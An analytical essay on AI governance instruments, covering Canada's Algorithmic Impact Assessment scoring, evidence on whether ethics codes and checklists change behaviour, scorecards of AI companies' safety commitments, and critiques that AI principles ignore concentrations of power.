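The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to a raw impact score. The tool deducts 15% from this score only if the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum. The result is the "current score", and its percentage of the maximum raw score determines the impact level.

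Suppose a department wants to buy a commercial system that recommends which applicants should receive a disability benefit, and that its answers produce these scores:

| Area | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 92 |
| Consultations | 10 | 7 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 67 | 54 |
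| Mitigation score | 77 | 61 |

The department falls just short of the 61.6 points (80% of 77) needed for the deduction, so its current score stays at 92, or 54% of 169. This puts the system in Level III.

What follows from each level is in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. These are the main differences in its 2023 text:

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Explanation | Approval to operate |
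|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | General, published | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | To each client refused a benefit or service | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | As Level II | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | As Level II | Treasury Board |

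The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* mentions transparency, senior accountability and testing in a summary of the changes. According to the 2026 guidance on the tool, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

If the department gains one more mitigation point, perhaps by agreeing to publish a document it had planned to keep internal, its mitigation score rises to 62 and it qualifies for the deduction. The current score becomes 92 × 0.85 = 78.2, or 46% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 table, the department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision or its deputy head to approve the system, even though the extra point may have had nothing to do with oversight.

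In defence of the rule, 80% is a demanding target, and a department that reaches it has probably taken real precautions. The deduction also doesn't change the impact level of many projects. With a raw score of 110, the project in the example would have stayed at Level III either way. But a deduction that grew in proportion to the mitigation score, up to the same 15%, would avoid the sudden jump at 80%. The extra point would then have lowered the department's score by only about 0.2.

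The instructions on missing information are harder to defend. They direct a department that does not know the answer to a question to select the lowest-scoring option. For mitigation questions this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk questions, a department that has not found out how its system might harm people can get a lower impact score than one that has.

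Adding up points can hide a missing safeguard. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) planned an AI assistant to help its staff clear a backlog of old pay cases. In PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, completed under an earlier version of the tool, the raw score was 54 and the mitigation score was 38, enough for a deduction that brought the current score down to 46, at Level II. PSPC qualified for the deduction although it answered that it had no process planned for clients who wished to challenge a decision. Points for audit trails, privacy measures and other safeguards made up for this gap, without anyone having to justify the trade-off. The directive separately requires departments to offer clients any recourse that applies, so the score did not excuse PSPC from that duty.

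On the same form, an expected benefit even raised the system's risk score. PSPC rated the likely effect on people's health and well-being as moderate, which added two points, and explained that the assistant would spare staff repetitive work and make their jobs more satisfying.

Scores can also conceal disagreement among the people an assessor consults. In a workshop that Mushkani describes, residents compared pictures of public spaces from a standard image generator with those from a version adapted to local preferences. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adapted version, 300 favoured the standard one and 1,100 were neutral. An assessor could correctly report that 70% of those with a preference chose the adapted version, or that two-thirds of all judgements did not favour it. If the checklist had room for only one number, the assessor would have to choose between them.

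### Consequences and repetition

Canada's directive ties duties to a system's score. No score forbids a system, although a Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval. A department that ignores the directive can face any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. ALTAI gives an organisation a chart of its results and some recommendations, but even a very low score doesn't oblige it to act. The expert group may have had a good reason for this, because people are likely to answer more candidly when a bad answer can't hurt them. However, it also means that an organisation can complete the list, learn that nobody is able to stop its system, and carry on without fixing the problem.

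The strictest consequence is to withdraw the system. The US Department of Veterans Affairs told the Air Force Times that it discontinues any high-impact use of AI that it can't bring into compliance. The department's inventory lists some systems as retired but doesn't give the reasons, so readers can't tell from it whether any were retired because they failed an assessment.

Assessments also go out of date. Canadian departments complete theirs at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. After that, they review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. There is a good case for using both kinds of review, because sudden changes may need attention before the next scheduled review, which can still catch slow changes that nobody thought to report. The EDPS also wants institutions to reconsider their human oversight arrangements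 after each update, because a change in the system's logic can make the operators' training obsolete.

The questionnaire also changes, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so PSPC's score of 54 points is not equivalent to a 54 today.

### The same system under a new owner

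Another company could buy the supplier of the disability benefit system without changing the software, the data or the staff who use the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions, so readers can check what the purchase would change on the form.

The department has to state who developed the system, who configured it, who collected the data, who controls the data and whether the algorithm is a trade secret. The purchase of the supplier changes none of the multiple-choice answers. For example, the system's developer is still a "non-government third party". The department might update the company's name in a text box if the new owner renames it. No question covers who owns the supplier, how many other departments rely on it or what else the owner controls. The raw score would still be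 92, and the sale would not trigger a review because the system's functions and scope are unchanged.

The result is much the same if the buyer is a foreign state. The question about who collected the data has "a foreign government or non-government third party" as a single option, and the question about who controls the data has no option for a foreign government. One scored answer could change if the Canadian government bought the supplier, because control of the data might then pass from the private sector to the federal government.

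Canada has some protection against a supplier's power through the directive, though not through the score. The 2023 text requires a department that uses proprietary software to obtain every released version. The government must also keep the right to inspect and test the software, or have outsiders do so, for purposes such as an audit or court case. Those rights would still apply if the supplier changed owners, but the new owner could raise the price or stop issuing updates. The questionnaire has one question relevant to that danger, which is whether the department has a non-automated alternative if the system becomes unavailable for a long time.

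The sale would affect an ALTAI assessment even less. The introduction to ALTAI's fairness questions mentions harm from unfair competition, such as collusion over prices, but none of the questions covers it. The most relevant question is a general one about whether the system could harm society or democracy. An assessor might mention the new owner's influence there, but only after some thought.

Recording more would take little effort. In a British government record of an AI tool for assessing fraud risks, the Public Sector Fraud Authority names its outside supplier, Deloitte LLP, and gives the firm's role and company registration number. Readers can use the number to start looking for whoever controls the supplier, and updating it would take minutes.

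### Instruments with a larger unit

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (UNESCO, 2023), which helps states apply UNESCO's recommendation, assesses a whole country rather than a single system. It covers laws, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Its indicators include investment and computing capacity, which give some indication of how much capital and capability a country has. But national totals do not show who owns that capital and capability, and the sale of a domestic supplier to a foreign buyer could leave the totals unchanged.

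Under the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code, individual developers report on the actions the code lists, and the OECD publishes their answers. The framework could easily include a question about shareholders or market share, but its headings concern how a company manages risk.

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, still starts from a particular AI system but gives more weight to its setting. Assessors analyse the context, consult the people affected, rate the severity and likelihood of harms, and plan how to reduce them. If a politician's main donor bought the company that ranks a country's online news, an assessor could treat the purchase as a risk to democracy. But the assessor would have to think of this, because the method has no separate step for examining who owns the developer.

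The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more explicit about suppliers. It is a voluntary guide for organisations, with four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The "govern" function calls for policies on the risks of third-party software and data, and contingency plans in case a high-risk third-party system fails. A department that followed this advice would have good reason to review its benefit system after the sale. But it would be looking for risks to its own service, and could finish the review without asking how much of the market the new owner now controls.

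## Whether checklists change what organisations do

The best test of a checklist would compare similar organisations with and without one, and measure what they did rather than what they wrote on the form. Medicine has come fairly close to this with a surgical checklist. For AI, researchers have run a small experiment on a code of ethics, designed checklists with practitioners, and scored companies on their public promises. The scores give a fair idea of how far companies fall short of their promises, but much less idea of what they would have done if they had promised nothing.

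### Codes and checklists in the hands of practitioners

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects the decisions people make. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each of 11 dilemmas, participants then chose between two courses of action or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, a developer could finish work by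 downloading the company's source code to a personal hard drive or by staying late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any of the 11 dilemmas. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the team's university, that an up-to-date code was still admirable, but that the profession now had to find out what would promote ethical behaviour.

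This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the ACM's text added to a general appeal to ethics. Some dilemmas were too easy to reveal an effect. In one, only 1 of the 34 students without the ACM code chose to take the company's source code home, which left almost no room for improvement. The groups were also too small to detect moderate effects. In a dilemma about collecting user data, 15 of the 29 students with the ACM code (52%) chose the second option, compared with 12 of the 34 without it (35%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

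A news story may have had more influence than the code. One dilemma resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, while the other students were significantly more willing to do so. But awareness of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

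Critics of codes have relied heavily on this experiment. Both *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cite it to argue that codes do little to guide developers. Evidence from other fields is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions in simulated cases when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

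A checklist requires more work from people than a code does, because they have to answer it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They concluded that it could turn improvised habits into a regular process and give more influence to individual employees who were already pressing for fairness. They also warned that its effect might depend on the organisation's culture. This was a design study, so it shows what practitioners hoped a checklist would do, not whether any system became fairer. The team had reason for caution, since checklists have a mixed record in other fields. According to ETCentric's *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist*, the team pointed to cases in aviation, medicine and structural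 engineering where people had misused or ignored them.

Later research has mostly studied how checklists are used. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) starts from earlier findings that practitioners do not use fairness tools as the designers intended, partly for organisational reasons. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) addresses the problem that a checklist general enough for every team may be too general for any of them, and studies how practitioners adapt one to their own setting. Adaptation makes results harder to measure, because two teams that have rewritten the same checklist are no longer using the same one.

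In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Wong, Madaio and Merrill analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits. Many called for wide consultation, but the toolkits mostly treated ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and gave little guidance on dealing with managers or others who could block that work. An engineer could therefore follow a toolkit, find a serious fault and have no advice on what to do if a product manager decided to launch anyway. This fits with surveys that Carroll and colleagues cite, in which AI developers understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but reported pressure to concentrate on performance and innovation.

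### What happened with the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, each a definite act such as confirming the patient's identity or counting the sponges. The team in the operating theatre goes through them aloud at three points in an operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared results for almost 4,000 patients before eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist and almost 4,000 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. Observers also checked six safety practices directly. The share of patients for whom the team carried out all six rose from 34% to 57%, so the staff had changed their practice as well as their records.

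Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced one. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. A modest benefit is still possible, but the results rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the first study.

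In a commentary published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but ticking a box is much easier than getting a surgeon to stop and listen to a nurse. The first eight hospitals had local leaders who introduced the list, trained staff and told them where they were falling short, whereas Ontario's hospitals were under pressure to report that they had completed the list.

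The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could explain part of the fall in deaths, and patients in Ontario had a lower risk to begin with. Both explanations could be true, and the data cannot show how much each contributes.

Ontario is the more worrying precedent for AI, because most AI checklists, like Ontario's surgical one, rely on the organisation's own report that it completed them. They also lack the quick feedback that the surgical checklist had everywhere. A hospital learns within weeks whether a patient has died or developed an infection, but a company may never find out whether it correctly answered a question about harm to democracy.

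### Scores for keeping promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

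The lowest-scoring item was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The paper gives the average score as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The averages differ because Palantir has zero in the first and full marks in the second. The item ranks last either way. But the researchers scored what companies disclosed, and a company may protect its weights well and have good reason not to describe how.

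High scores need equally careful interpretation. The average for watermarking and similar methods of tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. All sixteen companies reported on what their models can do, which companies selling models would probably do without a commitment. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required evidence that the teams had adequate resources or the authority to act. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

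Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may help a company keep its promises, but it is at least as likely that the companies that joined already had large safety teams and more to publish. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the commitments, and they recommend that future signatories report what they changed because they signed.

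The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are easier to count. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that four more companies had joined the original sixteen by December 2025, and that twelve of the twenty had published a framework, including ten of the original signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute among those that had not, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

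The number of companies found to have kept the promise depends on the standard used. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether companies had kept every part of it and found that most of the sixteen had not. It counted Meta and xAI among the failures, although METR lists both as having published a policy, in xAI's case a draft.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

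Nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices, so a low score by its standards is not surprising. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. This suggests that a lack of technical knowledge isn't the main obstacle there.

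The broadest scoring exercise is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute then converted the grades to numbers between 0 and 4.3 and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33. Companies did worst on existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), where the best grade was D+ and six of the nine failed.

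| Study | What it scored | Highest | Lowest | Weakest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping White House commitments, 16 companies | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% | Security of model weights |
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% | Among the weakest: unknown risks, risk tolerance |
| Future of Life Institute | Public evidence and survey answers, 9 companies | Anthropic, 2.66 of 4.3 | Mistral, 0.33 of 4.3 | Existential safety |

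The last two studies are not fully independent, because the index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which produced the other study. All three studies rely mainly on what companies choose to publish.

The index sometimes compares a company's written policy with its conduct, and the two often differ. Its reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They found similar mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. A company can also do more than its written policy requires. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, yet it has regularly published reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted.

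### When the author withdraws the principle

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The revised principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

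A reviewer correctly applying Google's 2018 principles could have stopped a weapons project with one question, while one correctly applying the 2025 version might have to approve the same project. Google needed nobody else's consent to make the change and faced no penalty for it. It may have had good reasons, and an organisation that could never revise its principles could not correct mistakes in them. But people outside Google who had relied on the 2018 pledge had no say in whether those reasons were good enough.

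The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. The same four have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to such a pause, but the February 2026 version promises only to consider one, depending on what competitors do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of that policy since September 2023. Policies for a fast-changing technology should change, so frequent revision doesn't necessarily mean retreat. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change adapts a policy or weakens it unless the company publishes a log of changes with its reasons.

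An overall score can hide a withdrawal of this kind. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, after it had weakened its promise to pause. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the indicators and the panel had changed somewhat. Still, a reader who followed only the total would not have seen that the company had given up one of its most important commitments. Canada's scoring tool has the same weakness.

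Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. California's SB 53 is a partial replacement. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes breaking a promise more expensive, but a company can respond by promising less. For example, a framework under which the company "may consider" a pause is very hard to violate.

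### Whether principles are useless

Mittelstadt claimed only that principles *alone* cannot guarantee ethical AI. Luke Munn went further in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), calling AI principles meaningless because they are too vague and contested to settle anything, isolated because the industry and the education around them largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. Björn Lundgren replied in *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) that such shortcomings do not make guidelines useless.

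The evidence supports Mittelstadt's claim about as strongly as this kind of evidence can. Sixteen companies signed much the same commitments but scored between 13% and 83%, so the text cannot have determined what they did. Several of the Seoul signatories did not publish the document they had promised. These results show that signing a commitment does not prove that a company keeps it.

Munn's stronger claim requires evidence that companies would have behaved just as well without principles, and none of the scores provide it. A company that scored 53% might have scored 50% without its commitments, or 20%. The ACM experiment had a comparison group, but it tested the effect of a few minutes' reading on people with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence about a company that has written a rule into its approval process.

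In some cases, a stated limit also seems to have cost a company business. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This suggests the principle had some effect, unless the company would have refused anyway. But the same source illustrates Munn's complaint about vagueness. When an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he did not know how the military had used the system. He nevertheless maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

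Principles can also be useful to people other than those who sign them. Without the Seoul commitments, METR and the Midas Project would have had no promise against which to count failures. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The study's author interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and found that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. Principles are useful in this way only if somebody is willing to apply pressure, and customers may not be. In the survey by Carroll and colleagues, the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any ethical principle in an AI service except responsibility.

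A better test could settle much of the remaining disagreement. A government that planned to require a checklist everywhere could introduce it in a randomly chosen half of its departments a year before the rest. It could then plant the same errors in comparable systems in both halves and record how many the staff caught, how long they took, and how often anyone stopped the system.

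## The argument that principles leave power out, and the replies

On 19 November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told a summit in Geneva that AI was "governed in an almost mediaeval way: by a select few" (Kitson 2026, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*). He added that people discussing the chances that AI will bring down civilisation should ask "who decides what chances we take?" Türk had already told the UN Human Rights Council in September that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*.

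Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, and Bill Baer, a former head of federal antitrust enforcement, make a similar charge against the White House's National Policy Framework for AI. In *The empty national AI policy framework* (Brookings, 2026), they argue that the framework lists the effects of AI but ignores the power and competition that produce them. They propose four principles of their own (accountability, access, agency and action), so they object to what the existing principles cover, not to principles as such.

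Complaints like these usually combine four arguments. The first is that frameworks assess systems, although people hold the power. The second is that the frameworks' wording lets parties with opposed interests sign the same text. The third is that companies and governments use frameworks to put off legislation. The fourth is that even a safe and obedient advanced AI system could leave most people without influence. These arguments need different evidence, and one can apply to a framework when another does not. For example, the third would not apply to a binding law that required bias tests for every model, but that law could still ignore who owns the models.

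### Assessing systems when people hold the power

The best-known version of this argument is Pratyusha Kalluri's 2020 *Nature* article, "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) summarises Kalluri's view as being that ethical thinking is genuine only if it improves the material conditions of the most marginalised people and moves power from the most powerful to the least powerful.

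The argument is that power over AI belongs to people and organisations, but most assessments examine AI systems, so an assessor can do the job perfectly and learn nothing about power. Birhane and colleagues add that "debiasing" a dataset may do harm by giving the impression that the problem has gone away and making people less inclined to look for its causes in society. They read 526 papers published by two leading AI ethics conferences between 2018 and 2021, and found that most had commendable goals but treated the harm to marginalised groups only shallowly. This finding is about academic research and concerns who gets hurt more than who is in control, so it supports Kalluri's argument only indirectly.

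An assessment of an AI system can miss the influence of its buyers. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, describe an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, based on how much each patient's healthcare had cost. It turned away African-American patients at a higher rate than white patients. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the buyers, who put cutting costs ahead of reducing inequality when they chose suppliers. A developer could replace the cost measure with a better one and pass a fairness checklist, but the same buyers would decide which values the next algorithm served. Still, testing the system first revealed the disparity, and correcting the measure would help patients even if the buyers did not change.

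LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion using the economic concept of a "principal", someone who delegates a task to an agent. An AI system usually has several principals, including its developer, its users and the people its decisions affect, and they may want different things. A system can therefore perform almost perfectly, and be fully transparent, while serving one group at the expense of the others.

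The Institute for Human Rights and Business suggests in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) that corporate responsibility frameworks neglect power because they focus on what people can measure and standardise, and the concentration of power is hard to quantify. This can only be part of the explanation, because some facts about power, such as who has a majority of the voting shares, are easier to establish than whether a model is fair.

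### Two worlds with the same score

A short proof supports Kalluri's argument, as long as the claim stays narrow. Imagine two worlds, each with twenty hospitals, and suppose that every hospital uses an identical copy of a system that decides which patients a doctor sees first. In world A, one company owns all twenty copies. In world B, twenty unconnected companies own one each. Let *s* stand for the properties of the system and *h* for the pattern of ownership. If a checklist's score depends only on the properties of the system, then for some function *f*:

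score = f(s)

The worlds differ in *h*, but *h* does not appear in the formula. Since *s* is the same in both:

score in world A = f(s) = score in world B

If the system gets 80 out of 100 in one world, it gets 80 in the other, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell which world it came from. Because *f* can be any function, changing the weights or adding more questions about the system cannot solve the problem.

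This proves that such a score does not measure power, but it does not prove that world A is worse. The single owner might correct a dangerous fault in all twenty hospitals overnight, while some of the twenty owners might take months. The proof also does not show that every framework scores only systems. The monopoly clauses in UNESCO's framework and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* both distinguish the two worlds. Canada's scored questionnaire comes much closer to meeting the proof's assumption, since the sale of the supplier in the earlier example left the score at 92.

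The two worlds differ in what could happen next. If the owner in world A doubles the price or starts to favour patients with private insurance, every hospital has to accept the change or do without the system. In world B, a hospital with a bad supplier can turn to nineteen others. The owner in world A may never do either, but the definition of domination in terms of unused power was meant to cover this kind of case.

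Leaving power out of AI principles is not always a fault, because other institutions may deal with it. A car's roadworthiness test doesn't cover who owns the motor industry, but competition authorities examine mergers between carmakers. Competition law may be the better tool for AI as well. A competition authority can demand internal documents and block a purchase, while the hospital manager who fills in a checklist can do neither and can't see the whole market. Some critics of AI principles partly agree. *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* (2023), a submission to the UN by the non-governmental organisation IT for Change, criticises companies and governments for treating AI regulation as if it had to start from nothing, when precedents from competition law, consumer protection and corporate governance could extend to it.

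Critics can answer that competition law covers only part of the problem. Authorities generally ask whether a merger or practice harms competition in a particular market. Two AI companies could compete on price while each had a chief executive whom nobody outside the company could overrule, and a government that built its own models might fall outside competition law. Although Baer used to enforce American antitrust law, he joins Wheeler in calling for an expert federal agency to set rules for AI companies. Anyone who relies on the division of labour between checklists and competition law should at least confirm that an authority is looking at the market in question.

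Another reply is that clauses on accountability and fairness address power indirectly. An accountability clause may require each hospital to record who can withdraw the system. In world A, all twenty forms would give the same name, while in world B they would give twenty different names. But this difference would show only if somebody compares the forms and the forms require a name, since a hospital in either world could truthfully write "the supplier".

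*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) responds more directly by building Kalluri's question into guidance for product managers. It focuses on how harm arises from imbalances of power rather than on bias, a word with so many mathematical definitions that engineers may find it unworkable. It recommends shifting power towards users and discussing internally what the company is or isn't willing to do. A product manager could act on this by giving users a way to overturn a decision, but would find it much harder to question who controls the company. In practice, managers may therefore examine power only within the limits of their own authority.

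Even Türk turned from the people who control AI to the systems themselves at one point in the Geneva speech. Asked in effect what models should learn, Türk suggested giving them the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "as the task". Honouring every article would make a model much better, but it would not change who owns the model.

### Words that everyone can sign

A trade union and a warehouse company can both endorse human oversight. The union may mean that a person with time to read the file must decide every dismissal, while the company may mean that a manager clicks "approve". According to the argument from false consensus, people affected by AI have conflicting interests but sign the same text because each side can read its words in its own way. Observers then mistake agreement on the words for agreement on what to do, and whoever already runs the system settles the conflict in practice.

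Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, analysed seven prominent statements of AI values published between December 2015 and May 2018. They used frame analysis, a method that examines which problems and solutions a text emphasises and which it omits. They found that the statements never treated business decisions as needing the same scrutiny as design decisions. The statements also presented AI's arrival as inevitable, so the only ethical course they offered was to build it better.

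The critics' most revealing case is the Montreal Declaration, which academics and practitioners in that city drew up. Its section on justice raised the problem of power and wealth being concentrated in a few AI companies, but the principle that followed called for developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination, and didn't mention the companies. The Toronto Declaration, by human rights groups, came closest to accepting that some systems should not exist, but where the risks were too high it asked private companies only to "consider not deploying" them. Axon, which makes police equipment, set up an ethics board but made clear that the board could not veto its plans.

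Greene and colleagues chose seven statements for their prominence, and these cannot represent the hundreds that exist. All seven predate the UNESCO recommendation, which does contain a clause on monopolies. The study is good evidence of how a concern about power can be raised when discussing a problem and then left out of the principle, but it cannot show how often this has happened since.

A consensus can also look wider than it is because some parties were absent. Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google's subsidiary DeepMind, borrow a model from the study of colonialism in which a "metropole", or centre, sets norms for a periphery. They note that the 84-document study of AI guidelines found few from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. They fear that as partner countries adopt the OECD principles, the countries that wrote principles first will gain a lasting advantage,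 and poorer ones will end up with rules that do not suit their needs. They also warn that the metropole model can reduce a complicated world to "the West and the rest".

One of the critics' examples complicates their argument. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not see their interests represented in it. The text brought a conflict into the open by giving three governments something definite to refuse. The critics could reasonably reply that this supports them, because the declaration lost signatures by affecting particular interests, which a declaration in favour of fairness would not do. A long list of signatories may therefore be a sign of vagueness, though it need not be, since nearly all governments condemn slavery and that word is not vague.

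Tafani, in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, makes the stronger claim that talk of AI ethics neutralises social conflict by replacing political struggle with the promise of technology. Recent events count against this, at least as a general description. IHRB reports that communities in a growing number of countries are mobilising against large data centres, and that American lawmakers have proposed a federal moratorium on some of them. Years of published principles have evidently not pacified these people. IHRB's account does support a more modest version of the claim, because residents often report that companies consult them and then carry on as before. Such consultation satisfies a principle of stakeholder engagement without giving residents any power, in Dahl's sense, over the outcome.

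The best defence of widely shared wording is that it gives weak parties a text to cite. A consumer group in a small country has little leverage over a foreign AI company, but it can remind its own government that UNESCO's member states agreed to prevent abuse of dominant market positions. Although IHRB criticises corporate frameworks, it calls the UNESCO and OECD texts partial but instructive, and draws on them to argue that those affected should have a real say. Agreement on wording can also be useful when people disagree about the reasons for it, as it was for Beauchamp and Childress.

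However, strong parties can cite the same text, and they can usually afford more lawyers to do it. IT for Change argues that powerful organisations have often co-opted the language of "responsible AI" to spread accountability thinly and evade liability, until little remains of it except product safety. The union in the warehouse would prefer a vague principle to none, because it could at least ask how a click counts as oversight. But it would be much better off with a clause requiring a named person to read each file, because the company could not then claim that it already complied.

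### Ethics in place of law

Even a precise clause on power would help little if its main effect was to stop a legislature from acting. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation. From “ethics-washing” to ethics-shopping?*, argued that companies and governments often turn to ethics because it is easier than regulation. On this reasoning, when a scandal leads to demands for action, an ethical commitment is an easy way to meet them. The pressure for binding rules then subsides, and the people affected by the technology are left with a promise they cannot enforce.

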